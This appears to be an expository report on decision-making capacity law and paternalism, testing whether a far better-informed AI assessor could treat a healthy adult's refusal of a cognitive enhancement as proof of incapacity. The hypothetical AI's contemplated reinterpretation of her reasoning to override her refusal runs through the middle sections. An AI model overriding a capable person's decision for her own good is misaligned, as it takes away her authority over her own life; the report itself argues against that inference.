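# Decision-making capacity and the far better-informed assessor: does judging how people decide turn into judging what they decide?

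## How decision-making capacity is tested, and why an unwise choice is not enough

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, to the degree needed for the decision to bind others. Doctors must respect a refusal of treatment from a patient with capacity, even if they think it foolish. If the patient lacks capacity, somebody else decides. This report uses "capacity" and "competence" interchangeably, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* does in medical contexts, though some writers keep "competence" for a court's ruling and "capacity" for a clinician's judgment. Courts and clinicians in many countries now test capacity by how a person reaches a decision, and try to leave aside whether the decision is a good one.

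That separation is harder to maintain when the assessor knows far more than the person choosing. Suppose a superintelligent AI offers a cognitive enhancement to Ada, a healthy adult, and explains in plain words what the enhancement would do. Ada refuses. She can repeat the explanation, remember it, weigh it against her own reasons and state her decision, so she passes the ordinary test of capacity. The AI, which knows much more than she does about the consequences of either choice, is 99% sure that the enhancement would make her life go much better. Ada may be mistaken without having reasoned badly, as people with limited information often are. But the AI might treat the refusal itself as proof that her reasoning was faulty. If it is allowed to do that, the test of how people decide becomes a test of what they decide, at least for people facing such a well-informed assessor.

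An assessor's mistake about capacity would be serious, because it would either leave someone who lacks capacity without protection or stop someone who has it from directing her own life.

### Status, outcome and function

The Law Commission, the public body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, distinguished three tests of capacity in *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making: An Overview* (1991).

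A status test treats a person as incapable because of a category such as age or diagnosis, regardless of how belonging to that category affects the person. The Commission accepted that such rough rules have their uses, as with a minimum voting age, but thought it a gross oversimplification to hold that nobody on a long-stay geriatric ward can make a will. Baroness Hale gave a harsher example in *R v C* (2009), a House of Lords case about a sexual offence against a woman with a mental disorder. A 1956 English statute had made it a crime for a man to have extramarital intercourse with any woman whom the law classed as a "defective". The rule covered some women who were quite able to choose their partners, and it left out people with other disorders who were unable to do so.

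Under an outcome test, a person lacks capacity if the assessor judges her decision to be bad. Anyone who rejects conventional wisdom, or whose choice conflicts with the assessor's values, then lacks capacity by definition. A functional test assesses a person's ability to make a particular decision, based on whether she understands its general nature and likely consequences and can communicate her choice. The result applies only to that decision at that time. The same person may be able to consent to a blood test but unable to manage a lawsuit, or able to do both in the morning and neither at night.

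The Commission preferred the functional test. In 1991 it objected that the status and outcome tests take too little account of personal values and tend to undermine respect for individual rights. In its final report of 1995, which Baroness Hale quoted, it called the status test "quite out of tune" with the aim of letting people take whatever decisions they can. It wrote that the outcome test "penalises individuality and demands conformity at the expense of personal autonomy". These reasons are mostly moral, and the Commission allowed that status and outcome might both be useful as signs of possible incapacity.

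The Commission also had practical reasons to worry. American and Australian research suggested that doctors favour treatment, and so set an easier test for patients who accept a promising treatment than for those who refuse it. Many respondents to the Commission's consultation believed that doctors were in effect applying an outcome test, according to The Small Places' *What is mental capacity* (2011), notes on a blog about English capacity law.

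One stricter version of the functional test would have come close to settling Ada's case. In a second consultation paper, *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1993), the Commission considered a proposal that, to have capacity, a person must also make a "rational" decision. The proposal was meant to cover people whose reasoning was so distorted that they needed protection, and a decision could still be rational even if most people would decide otherwise. The Commission used gambling as an example. Someone who knows the odds and bets anyway may just enjoy the risk, but perhaps the gambler lacks capacity if the possible loss is so disastrous that no reasonable person could accept it.

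The Commission provisionally rejected the proposal, mainly because nobody can in practice separate a demand for rational reasoning from a demand for a rational result. People who agree on the facts weigh them differently because their values differ, and an assessor who asks whether the weighing was rational will end up asking whether the decision was reasonable. The Commission also saw some merit in a "right to be wrong". The first argument depends on human assessors being unable to judge other people's reasoning objectively and without prejudice. It would not apply to an AI that could do so, but the right to be wrong still would, because it does not depend on the assessor's limits.

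### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

Parliament adopted the functional test in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs England and Wales. Section 1 requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity unless someone proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities. Before concluding that a person cannot decide, others must take all practicable steps to help the person decide. Under the section's unwise-decision principle, nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

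Section 3 defines the inability. A person cannot make a decision if she cannot do one of four things:

- understand the relevant information;
- retain it, if only for a short time;
- use or weigh it in the course of deciding;
- communicate the decision by any means.

Ada plainly understands, retains and communicates, so a dispute about her would concern the ability to use or weigh information. According to Baroness Hale's account of the 1995 report, the Commission looked beyond understanding with two examples in mind, a person with anorexia who always decides not to eat and a person whose disability leaves her unable to resist somebody stronger. Both understand their situation, but compulsion or pressure prevents them from acting on that understanding. Nothing like this affects Ada. However, the statutory words are wider than the examples, and an assessor could try to apply them to someone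 who merely weighs information poorly.

The relevant information includes the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of deciding either way. As The Small Places observes, an assessor can hardly apply this phrase without taking a view on which consequences are foreseeable and which claims about them are true. The problem is greater with a superintelligent assessor, which can foresee a great deal that Ada cannot. If she had to understand all of it, she would fail the test, and so would every other human being. Section 3 counts against requiring this, since it is enough under that section that a person can follow an explanation suited to her circumstances, in simple language if need be. Writers on capacity also widely accept that any acceptable account must count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time, a requirement the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "inclusivity".

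American clinicians and courts use a similar list, developed by the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. It covers four abilities, which are expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating what the facts mean for oneself, and reasoning with them. The English list does not include appreciation separately. At its simplest, appreciation requires the patient to believe that the information applies to her. The Encyclopedia describes a confused woman who can repeat her surgeons' warning about her gangrenous feet but talks about what she will do once they have healed.

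The English Act has a further requirement that the four-abilities model lacks. Under section 2, a person's inability to decide must result from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works. The Law Commission had favoured a similar threshold in 1993, when it proposed to require a mental disorder. It feared that the functional test, which is hard to define and apply, would not be enough on its own, and it wanted to prevent protective powers from being used on people who were only eccentric or did not want to manage their affairs. Critics replied that a medical label stigmatises people and is legally and morally irrelevant. A United Nations committee on disability rights has since attacked the whole practice of denying people legal authority because of deficits in mental capacity, which it regards as discrimination. Boyle reports in *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision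 Relevant to Their Capacity* that law reform bodies in the English-speaking world have declined to follow the committee.

The threshold protects Ada strongly. She is healthy, so under the English Act she has capacity whatever the AI thinks of her reasoning. The AI could avoid this result only by calling the supposed fault in her reasoning a disturbance in the functioning of her mind. It would then be inferring both the disturbance and the inability from a single refusal, and the threshold would add no protection. Some legal systems have no such threshold. New Zealand's guardianship statute, for instance, has no disability precondition, so capacity there depends entirely on the functional test.

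### The word "merely"

The Law Commission doubted in 1993 that the law needed an express rule about unwise decisions, since its proposed definition already directed assessors to the process of deciding, but ministers wanted one. *From Best Interests to Better Interests* (2021), a study in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, quotes the minister David Lammy's explanation to the House of Commons that everybody has done things that family or friends thought unwise, and that people with impaired capacity should have the same chance to express their individuality. Lord Brennan proposed an unsuccessful amendment that would have denied effect to decisions that the responsible doctor, or another decision maker, considered "wholly irrational". Under that amendment, an AI in the doctor's place could have set Ada's refusal aside based on its own opinion.

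The rule Parliament passed is weaker than it first appears. Under section 1(4), an assessor may not conclude that someone is unable to decide "merely" because her choice is unwise. That word seems to leave the assessor free to count the unwise choice together with other evidence. Boyle argues for this reading on the grounds that a fact can be relevant without being decisive, and that the word suggests the drafters expected wisdom to come into the assessment somewhere. At least one English judge has taken the stricter view that the outcome of a decision is "not relevant" to capacity, in a ruling reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J*.

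Boyle has the better case on the wording alone, but his reading gives the AI little reason to doubt Ada's capacity. An unwise choice may add weight to other signs of incapacity, and Ada shows none. The AI has her refusal and its own estimate of how much the refusal will harm her, and that estimate measures only how unwise the refusal is.

### What assessors may already infer from a choice

Defenders of the functional test allow an odd or dangerous decision to prompt a closer look. The Law Commission took this point from an American presidential commission on medical ethics, which held that disagreement with a patient's decision is a reason to begin evaluating capacity but is never enough to conclude the evaluation. (Some theorists would also apply a stricter standard to riskier choices.) Boyle notes that doctors generally presume capacity in patients who accept treatment and assess those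 who refuse. Two people with the same mental abilities can therefore end up with different legal powers because only one of them was tested. Had Ada said yes, nobody would have examined her reasoning. The AI may fairly question her again about her refusal, but it would be repeating a test she has already passed.

Assessors may also check whether the choice fits the person's own stated aims. In the procedure that Appelbaum and Grisso described in 1988, the clinician asks the patient which factors mattered most to the decision and how much weight each had, then looks at whether the decision broadly reflects them. This tests what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls internal rationality. The patient's relevant beliefs and values should be consistent, she should be able to rank her ends, and she should recognise which option serves them best. A believer who refuses a blood transfusion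 because her religion forbids it can meet this standard even if her doctors find the choice baffling. The Law Commission warned that a doctor using the procedure might decide that certain values or risks could not rationally count, and so deprive the patient of the freedom to act irrationally even when she knew what she was doing and why.

Suppose Ada refuses the enhancement, yet says that she wants a sharper memory more than anything, believes the enhancement would safely give her one, and can think of nothing against it. Her refusal is puzzling given her own aims and beliefs, so the AI has reason to ask more. If she says instead that she wants to live her life with the mind she has, the refusal fits. The AI doesn't need to rank her aims for her in either case, but it does need to use her beliefs about the options. If it uses its own forecasts instead, it will find a poor fit wherever it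 thinks Ada is mistaken, and so it will be checking whether she is right.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. Soft paternalists accept it only when the choice is not sufficiently voluntary or the person lacks capacity. Hard paternalists accept it even when the person has capacity and chooses voluntarily. Taking a glass from someone who does not know it contains antifreeze is soft paternalism, and taking cigarettes from a smoker who knows and accepts the risks is hard paternalism.

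A hard paternalist could override Ada's choice without assessing her reasoning. On that view, the near-certainty of a much better life might outweigh the wrong of forcing it on her. A soft paternalist can't make that argument and would have to show that her choice is involuntary. Nobody has threatened or deceived Ada, and she knows what she is turning down, so the only ground left is that she lacks capacity.

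English law has much the same structure. Section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects a carer who takes reasonable steps to establish whether a person has capacity, and who reasonably believes both that the person lacks it and that an act of care is in their best interests. The carer is then no more liable for the act than if the person had consented. The section does not protect a carer who overrides a capable person for that person's own good.

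Even if Ada were found to lack capacity, the AI could not do whatever it thought best. Whoever decided for her under the Act would have to consider her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and whether something less restrictive would serve the purpose. But she would no longer have the final say. A soft paternalist who is sure that Ada is making a terrible mistake therefore has a strong motive to find some fault in how she decided.

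## The argument from near-certain harm to faulty reasoning

An assessor looking for a fault in how Ada decided could start from the harm and work backwards. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. The assessor is nearly certain that the choice harms the chooser.
2. A sound reasoner would almost never make such a choice.
3. So the choice is strong evidence that the chooser's reasoning was faulty.
4. Faulty reasoning of this kind is incapacity.

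The chooser therefore probably lacks capacity. In Ada's case, the AI assumes that hardly anyone thinking clearly would refuse the enhancement, infers that her reasoning is probably faulty, and concludes that she cannot make this decision. It doesn't identify anything she misunderstood, forgot or failed to weigh. The argument treats a forgone benefit as a harm, which some theories of harm would dispute. Even so, the AI's 99% certainty may well be enough for premise 1, and the doubtful steps are the later ones.

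If the argument works, the functional test collapses into an outcome test, which could mean either that the two tests give the same results or that they check the same thing. Suppose one examiner marks only the working in a mathematics paper and another marks only the answers. If the candidates with wrong answers are exactly those who made a slip in the working, both examiners will award the same grades. They are still checking different things, because a candidate who calculated perfectly from a misprinted question would pass with the first and fail with the second. But if the first examiner starts to call any working faulty when it ends in a wrong answer, whatever the steps look like, she is marking answers too, and nothing in the working could change her grade.

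In the same way, the functional and outcome tests might assess different things but give the same verdicts, or "incapable" might come to mean "chooses badly". Premises 1 to 3 can produce only a collapse of verdicts, because under them the harmful choice is only evidence of a fault, and evidence can be misleading. But if the AI can describe the fault only as whatever led Ada to a harmful choice, "incapable" has also come to mean "chooses badly". Nothing she could say about how she decided would then count in her favour. The unwise-decision principle would protect nobody, since any sufficiently unwise decision would be incapable by definition.

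### Feinberg's presumption about dangerous choices

The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a similar inference in *Harm to Self* (1986), the third volume of his work on the moral limits of the criminal law. He was a soft paternalist who also let the state restrain people for as long as it takes to find out whether a self-harming choice is voluntary. In his example, John Doe is about to chop off his own hand with an axe. A policeman may stop him by force, because almost nobody in his right mind would choose to do that. This is only a presumption, and a tribunal would then have to establish whether the choice was really Doe's, not whether it was wise. Doe could help his case by giving a reason for wanting to lose the hand, even a bad one, if it made his conduct more intelligible.

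Feinberg based the presumption on how rarely people choose such things voluntarily. Grave or irreversible harm gave him another reason for care, but the inference did not depend on it. He argued that people rarely season their eggs with arsenic on purpose. Doing it by mistake is also rare but more common, so an observer who knows nothing else should infer a mistake. The deadliness of arsenic matters because it explains why so few people would eat it knowingly. Premise 3 is supported in the same way, by comparing two frequencies.

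Feinberg thought that few kinds of conduct had statistics clear enough for this, apart from some forms of self-mutilation familiar to psychiatrists and ordinary blunders such as walking onto an unsafe bridge. His changing view of suicide shows how much his presumptions depended on such statistics. *Legal Paternalism* (1971), which he reprinted in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, held that we must always presume a wish to commit suicide to be nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise. By 1986 he thought that people kill themselves for such varied reasons, some of them rational, that the bare intention probably supports no presumption either way. He had also become more lenient about proof. The 1971 article required Doe to prove that he was calm, competent and free, though Feinberg had some doubt about whether that was too great a burden. In 1986 he called such a demand "a dubious compliment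 to Doe's autonomy" and left the tribunal to find the evidence.

Extreme danger can still raise the presumption. Feinberg thought that taking a drug for pleasure would strongly suggest irrationality if it gave an hour of mild euphoria and then a violently painful death. He also considered the grave risk from decades of smoking unreasonable to take, but he thought smoking was weak evidence of nonvoluntariness because many normal, rational people choose it. The AI would have to show that refusing the enhancement is more like taking the lethal drug than like smoking, and it can't show that with an estimate of the harm alone.

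### Ignorance, error and faulty reasoning

Feinberg's presumption is also less specific than premise 3. His observer presumes that the person is ignorant or mistaken about what he is doing, acting under compulsion, or incapacitated in some way. A man who mistakes arsenic for table salt may be reasoning well, since he wants salt on his eggs and has good reason to think that the jar contains it.

Ada is ignorant if she lacks a relevant fact, such as how people who accepted the enhancement felt ten years later. She is in error if she believes something false, such as that the enhancement would dull her sense of humour, even if she reasoned sensibly from everything she had read. Her reasoning is faulty if its steps are defective, for instance if she concludes from one friend's bad reaction that the enhancement harms everybody. She lacks capacity if she cannot make the decision, perhaps because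 she cannot hold the options in mind long enough to compare them.

A harmful choice suggests that at least one of these things has happened, or that the chooser has unusual values. A far better-informed assessor should consider ignorance among the first explanations, because it already knows that the chooser lacks most of the information it has.

This shows that premise 2 is ambiguous about what the sound reasoner knows. A sound reasoner who knew everything the AI knows might almost never refuse the enhancement. But to infer faulty reasoning from Ada's refusal, the AI needs to know how often sound reasoners refuse when they have only her information, and they could refuse quite often. Almost any sound reasoner would shake arsenic onto their eggs if it were in the salt jar and they didn't know. The AI could reduce the gap in information by telling Ada its forecast, but it is a further question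 whether she would then have to believe it.

Feinberg could justify interference without finding fault in a person's reasoning. He imagined a patient, Mr Roe, who asks his doctor for a drug and wrongly insists that it will not harm him. On this view, Roe does not voluntarily take a harmful drug, because he does not believe that it is harmful, so the state may protect him from his ignorance. The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that this would make every choice based on a mistake nonvoluntary. Feinberg accepted that he needed a limit. He would let a maverick scientist, Dr Brink, jump off a building to test plastic wings of his own design, despite long odds against him, provided that nobody knew for sure what would happen. But when people have nearly certain knowledge of the danger, he would stop even someone who stubbornly rejected clear evidence. He gave no figure for how certain that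 knowledge must be, so it is hard to say whether 99% would be enough.

On this approach, the AI might override Ada because she is mistaken, while conceding that she has capacity. Thaddeus Pope, who thinks hard paternalism is sometimes justified, argues that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover interference that is really hard paternalism. Overriding a capable adult who knows about the warning and disbelieves it seems to be interference of that kind. Either way, this argument differs from the one in the four premises, because someone can be wrong about the facts and still be able to decide.

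### How much a refusal proves

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Here it gives the chance that a person reasoned faultily, given that she refused:

P(faulty | refuses) = P(refuses | faulty) × P(faulty) ÷ [P(refuses | faulty) × P(faulty) + P(refuses | sound) × P(sound)]

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". To use made-up numbers, suppose the AI offers the enhancement to 10,000 people. Of these, 500 (5%) reason faultily about it, and half of those, 250, refuse. The other 9,500 reason soundly, and 30% of them, 2,850, also refuse. So 250 of the 3,100 people who refuse reasoned faultily, which is about 8%, not much more than the 5% among everyone who received the offer.

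The result changes sharply if sound reasoners refuse less often:

| Share of sound reasoners who refuse | Sound reasoners who refuse | Faulty reasoners among all who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,850 | 250 of 3,100 (8%) |
| 1% | 95 | 250 of 345 (72%) |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 250 of about 260 (96%) |

So the inference in premise 3 is good if premise 2 is true of people with Ada's information. With these numbers, faulty reasoning is more likely than not if fewer than about 2.6% of sound reasoners refuse. English law requires proof of incapacity only on the balance of probabilities, so an assessor who equated faulty reasoning with incapacity could claim to have met that standard from the probabilities alone. But the only evidence about Ada herself would be her unwise choice, and the unwise-decision principle rules out finding incapacity on that basis.

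Even in the 96% case, the functional and outcome tests would give different results for some people. The other 250 faulty reasoners accept the enhancement, so an outcome test would pass all of them, although they reasoned no better than the people it failed.

The figures also depend on how common faulty reasoning is. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, cite a meta-analysis that found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults and 26% of medical inpatients. Those are rates of incapacity for treatment decisions, so they are only a rough guide to how common faulty reasoning might be. If the AI used them in place of the 5%, and 1% of sound reasoners refused, the chance that someone who refused had reasoned faultily would be 59% for a healthy elderly person and 95% for an inpatient. An assessor who relied on such figures would bring back part of the status test,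 because two people who gave the same answer for the same reasons would get very different results depending on the groups they belong to.

### What the assessor's certainty leaves open

The calculation depends on how often people who reason soundly refuse, and the AI's confidence in its forecast does not determine that. If its confidence rose from 99% to 99.9%, people who had never heard the forecast would refuse just as often.

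Values matter as well as information. Feinberg listed five considerations for judging whether a risk is reasonable: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to achieve the goal, how much the goal is worth to that person, and whether there is a safer way to reach it. An expert can know far more than the chooser about the likelihoods and the alternatives. Feinberg called the worth of the goal "the intimately personal factor", and thought this was why outsiders find it so hard to judge whether a risk is reasonable.

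A cognitive enhancement could easily conflict with something a person values. In a passage that Feinberg quotes, Arneson imagines someone forcing adult education on a man who distrusts city ways and sees himself as a country person. He also imagines someone forcing therapy on Heathcliff, in *Wuthering Heights*, to rid him of his self-destructive passion for Catherine Earnshaw. Each man might reason better afterwards, but would lose something central to his idea of himself. Both could foresee this and refuse for that reason.

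Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 people reason soundly from values that favour refusal, and that 40% of them, or 1,200, refuse. The other 6,500 sound reasoners refuse at the 1% rate, which adds 65. Of the 1,515 people who now refuse, 250 have reasoned faultily, so the chance that a refuser has reasoned faultily is 17%. The AI could be as sure as before that each of these people would be better off with the enhancement, at least if it measures how well a life goes by something other than the person's own values.

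The AI might reply that it knows Ada well and that her values do not favour refusal. That would be a reason to use the lower rate for her. But the AI would also be judging whether her choice fits her own aims, which assessors can already do under the functional test.

It is also unclear where the AI would get a figure such as 1%. Nobody has records of how people respond to a new enhancement. Even with records, the AI would have to sort people into sound and faulty reasoners without looking at what they chose. If it counted every refuser as a faulty reasoner, it would find that sound reasoners never refuse, and each new refusal would look like conclusive proof of faulty reasoning. Feinberg warned against the same circular reasoning in cases of suspected mental illness. An assessor cannot argue that a choice must be a symptom of illness and then use the illness to show that the choice was nonvoluntary.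 There must be other evidence that the person is incapacitated.

### Looking at the reasoning itself

If the AI can tell sound from faulty reasoning without looking at people's choices, it can do the same for Ada. It might ask her to explain her reasons, vary the facts to see whether her answer changes as it should, and check whether she draws the right conclusions from what she believes. A superintelligent assessor could take this much further than any doctor could in an interview.

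Suppose the AI examines all 345 people who refuse in the 1% case, and is 50 times as likely to find reasoning sound when it is sound as when it is faulty. For simplicity, say that it clears all 95 sound reasoners and wrongly clears one in 50 of the 250 faulty ones, which is five people. Of the 100 people it clears, 5% have reasoned faultily, compared with 72% of all refusers before the inspection. The inspection cancels out the evidence from the refusal, because a faulty reasoner was 50 times as likely as a sound one to refuse but is only one-fiftieth as likely to pass. The probability of faulty reasoning therefore returns to its original 5%.

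The rarer a refusal is among sound reasoners, the more evidence it takes to outweigh it. If only 0.1% of them refused, the same finding would reduce the chance of faulty reasoning from 96% to 34%, and the AI would have good reason to look again. A second inspection with the same result, equally reliable and independent of the first, would lower the chance to about 1%. An assessor can reasonably use a surprising choice in this way, to decide how carefully to check, much as Feinberg wanted a more elaborate inquiry when the presumption was stronger.

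These figures assume that faulty reasoners who refuse are as likely to pass the inspection as faulty reasoners who accept, and that the same holds among sound reasoners. The assumption could fail in Ada's favour if the faults that lead people to refuse are unusually subtle. If the AI missed 50 of the 250 faulty refusers instead of five, about a third of the people it cleared would still have reasoned faultily. The assumption could also fail against her if the AI reads her explanation more harshly because it already knows that she refused. It would then be counting the refusal twice, once as evidence in its own right and once through its effect on the inspection. The AI could avoid this by examining her reasons before it learned her answer.

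Human doctors can see little of how a patient reasons, so it is understandable that they use the patient's choice as a clue. A superintelligent AI may need that clue much less. Its greater knowledge makes premise 1 easier to accept, but if that knowledge extends to people's reasoning, the AI has better evidence than the inference in premise 3 provides. If instead the AI is excellent at forecasting the effects of an enhancement but poor at following someone's thoughts, it would also struggle to find out how often sound reasoners refuse, and would have little basis for premise 2.

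Direct inspection could also reveal a real defect in Ada's reasoning that nobody had noticed. The AI would then have evidence about how she decided, and would not need to infer the defect from the harm.

### From faulty reasoning to incapacity

Even a real defect would not establish premise 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten and scrambled eggs the other time. The student still has the ability on the failed attempt. Likewise, a person who is able to weigh information can still weigh it badly on a given day. The question in English law is whether she is unable to weigh it. One bad decision is weak evidence of that, though a long run of similar mistakes would be stronger.

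Feinberg drew a similar distinction. He reserved "irrational", in its strict sense, for the conduct of people with a severe cognitive impairment, or conduct like theirs. An "unreasonable" act might result from a factual or reasoning error, a misjudged probability or a poor balancing of goals, and fully competent people commit such acts all the time. He thought only a competent person could be called foolish. In 1971 and again in 1986, he denied that unreasonableness in a particular matter could be strong evidence of general irrationality.

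A defender of premise 4 could answer that capacity concerns this particular decision, and that Ada was unable to reason properly about it even if she reasons well in general. This answer relies on the distinction Fogal and Schwan describe between general and specific abilities. A person has the general ability to do something if she could do it given the opportunity, so a golfer has the general ability to play golf even while sitting in an office. A specific ability also requires the opportunity, which obstacles such as exhaustion, a broken leg or high stakes can take away. Fogal and Schwan illustrate the effect of high stakes with Parker, a poor poker player who compulsively folds whenever the bet is high and may therefore be unable to decide freely when an opponent bets big.

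Parker's compulsion to fold disables him, and an observer could detect it without knowing whether folding was the right move. He would fold even the best hand at the table, perhaps while wishing he could stay in. In Ada's case, the AI would have to find something comparable, such as panic at the word "brain" that stops her from thinking about the offer. The AI could test for this by showing her the supposed flaw in her reasoning. If she sees it, corrects it and still refuses, she was able to reason about the decision all along. If she cannot understand the point no matter how many ways the AI explains it, she may have a real inability, provided that the point concerns her reasoning and doesn't just repeat the AI's forecast.

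People can reason badly and still have capacity, which also affects the figures. Suppose that one in ten of the 250 faulty refusers was unable to reason better, and that the rest were careless, hurried or stubborn. Then 25 of the 345 refusers in the 1% case would lack capacity, even though 72% had reasoned faultily. That is about 7%, far short of the balance of probabilities. The one in ten is a guess, but an assessor who treats faulty reasoning as incapacity is in effect assuming that all 250 lacked capacity.

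Feinberg's standard of voluntariness is harder to meet than a test of ability. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, under this standard, mistaken reasoning or lack of careful thought can make a choice less than fully voluntary, and the greater or more irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. A follower of Feinberg might therefore replace premise 4 with the claim that Ada's refusal is not voluntary enough. That would give the AI a case for interfering with this choice, but it would not show that she lacks the ability to make it. Arneson also describes a stricter opponent of paternalism, who would protect any choice that a competent adult makes without coercion or duress.

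One reason to look at ability is that people are usually answerable for mistakes they could have avoided. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that a person's claim against paternalistic interference rests on her capacity to be responsible for her decisions. On that view, Ada would not lose that claim by reasoning carelessly about the enhancement. If anything, her friends assume she could have thought harder when they complain that she should have.

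The AI could try to rescue premise 4 by raising the required standard of reasoning. Compared with a superintelligence, Ada weighs evidence crudely, overlooks most of what is relevant and has little idea how she would feel after the change, but the same is true of everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists have found that most people are very poor at predicting how future experiences will feel, and writers on capacity tend to leave the standard vague, probably so that most adults can pass.

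A superhuman standard would also make the refusal useless as evidence. If the reasoning of all 10,000 people is faulty by the AI's standard, those who accept are as incapable as those who refuse, and nobody could give valid consent to the enhancement. An AI that applied the standard only to people who refused would be using an outcome test.

The philosopher Daniel Wikler has argued that standards of competence can rise. In a chapter quoted at length in Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*, he observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but become incompetent in a city, because the majority arranges society to suit itself. He concludes that if enhancement made some people much more intelligent, they could rightly take away the rights of the rest for humane reasons. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) offers a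 classical-liberal reply that accepts paternalism towards the incompetent but defends the liberties of ordinary unenhanced people.

Wikler's point is serious for a world that has become too complicated for unenhanced people to understand. If Ada could no longer follow her choices, she might fail the ordinary functional test, and no one would need to infer faulty reasoning from the harm. But she can follow this choice, because the AI has explained it to her in plain words. The assessor's greater intelligence has not made the decision harder for her, and may have made it easier.

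## Whether a sound reasoner who has been told must defer

Telling Ada the forecast makes the AI's argument stronger. Suppose the AI gives her its 99% figure and shows her how its earlier forecasts turned out, and after thinking about this for a week she still refuses. She is now like someone who reads a warning on the salt jar and uses the salt anyway, because ignorance no longer explains her choice.

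This matters most for premise 2 of the numbered argument, that a sound reasoner would almost never make such a choice. The comparison is now with sound reasoners who also know what a far better-informed assessor thinks. If sound reasoning requires deference to such an assessor, Ada must replace her own judgment with the assessor's. Few sound reasoners would then still doubt the forecast, and if people usually choose what they believe is best for them, few would refuse.

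### The forecast as relevant information

The argument also applies to section 3(4) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which includes reasonably foreseeable consequences in the information relevant to a decision. If everything the AI could foresee counted, it could make anybody incapable by foreseeing more consequences than they could understand or weigh.

English judges have prevented this by limiting how much a person needs to understand. In the High Court case *LBL v RYJ & Anor* (2010), an 18-year-old with epilepsy and significant learning disabilities wanted to stay at her residential school. Her mother wanted to move her and argued that she could not understand the consequences of her choices. Mrs Justice Macur was sure that the young woman could not compare one-to-one teaching elsewhere with the one-to-five teaching she already had. But the young woman was only deciding whether to leave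 a place where she was happy, and she could understand and weigh the "salient details" of that decision. Requiring more would have held her to a higher standard than other people her age whose capacity nobody questioned.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2021 in *A Local Authority v JB*, about a man who wanted sexual relationships and might not understand that the other person must consent. The court accepted that understanding matters more when a decision could have grave consequences, including for other people. But it said that expecting him to envisage more consequences than people of full capacity do, or to analyse them more finely, would "derogate from personal autonomy".

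Ada therefore does not have to understand the AI's whole model of her future. But once she has heard the forecast itself, a court could easily treat it as a salient detail, because the AI can put it in one sentence and it concerns something that could change the rest of her life. The AI could not count the forecast against her if it had not told her about it. According to the checklist in Mental Health Law Online's report of *CT v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025), a Court of Protection case, assessors must share the relevant information, and the person does not have to identify it unaided.

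The limit in *JB* could shift, since it depends on how people of full capacity decide. If most people consulted an AI before every major decision, judges might expect a person to be able to understand such advice. Ada could meet that expectation too, because she understands what the AI predicts and how certain the prediction is.

Ada can also weigh the forecast, letting it count for something, without believing it. She might explain why she doubts it, say how bad it would be for her if it were true, and describe what further evidence would change her mind. In a 2007 case, Mr Justice Munby reasoned that someone who does not believe a piece of information does not truly understand it and so cannot use or weigh it. The Court of Appeal rejected this in 2024, in the case of a dying 19-year-old who did not accept her doctors' prognosis. Lady Justice King held that the Act contains "no specific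 requirement of belief", in one of the main passages reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*. Disbelief may lead a court to conclude that someone cannot understand or weigh the information, but it does not have to.

So Ada does not lack capacity under English law merely because she disbelieves the AI. But the law may simply tolerate bad reasoning, and the AI could still say that a sound reasoner would have believed it.

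### How far to trust someone who knows more

Philosophers have studied a closely related question, which is how people should respond when somebody disagrees with them. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, describes complete deference as treating an adviser as a guru. Roughly, this means believing what you expect the guru would believe if she had your extra evidence as well as her own. In symbols, with H for the claim in question:

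P(H | the guru's probability for H, given my extra evidence, is x) = x

Someone who treats a weather forecaster as a guru will usually adopt her 60% chance of rain. But if he can see that it is already raining, he should instead adopt the probability she would give if she could see it too.

Ada may have extra evidence of this kind. Perhaps she became miserable after every big change in her life and never told anyone. If she treats the AI as a guru, she should ask what it would forecast given this history, and the easiest way to find out is to tell the AI about it. If the AI's confidence is still 99% after it takes her history into account, that history gives her no further reason to disagree.

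Elga does not hold that everyone must have gurus. If an adviser is your equal, he defends giving her conclusions the same weight as your own. If you favoured yourself in every disagreement, you could conclude that you were the better judge without ever checking who had been right. Elga extends the view to advisers who are better or worse than you by making the weight depend on how likely you think you are, before thinking the matter through, to be right if the two of you disagree.

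Suppose that the AI is right on 99% of yes-or-no questions, that Ada is right on 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 30% of questions, and the AI will be right in about 98% of those cases, so Ada would nearly always be mistaken if she overrode it.

Ada might answer that this forecast is so implausible that the AI must be unreliable about enhancements. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, divides theories of disagreement into "Steadfast" ones, which usually let people keep their confidence, and "Conciliatory" ones, which often require them to revise it. Christensen's principle of Independence, which supports the conciliatory side, requires that I assess the other person's belief "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief", as quoted in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in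 the Face of Disagreement* (2016). The principle is meant to stop people from reasoning that a claim is true, so anyone who denies it is wrong, so the denial is no evidence against it. Under Independence, Ada would have to judge the AI by its record or its makers' interests, not by how strange its advice seems to her. Philosophers still dispute the principle, and the 2016 paper offers counterexamples before proposing a revised version.

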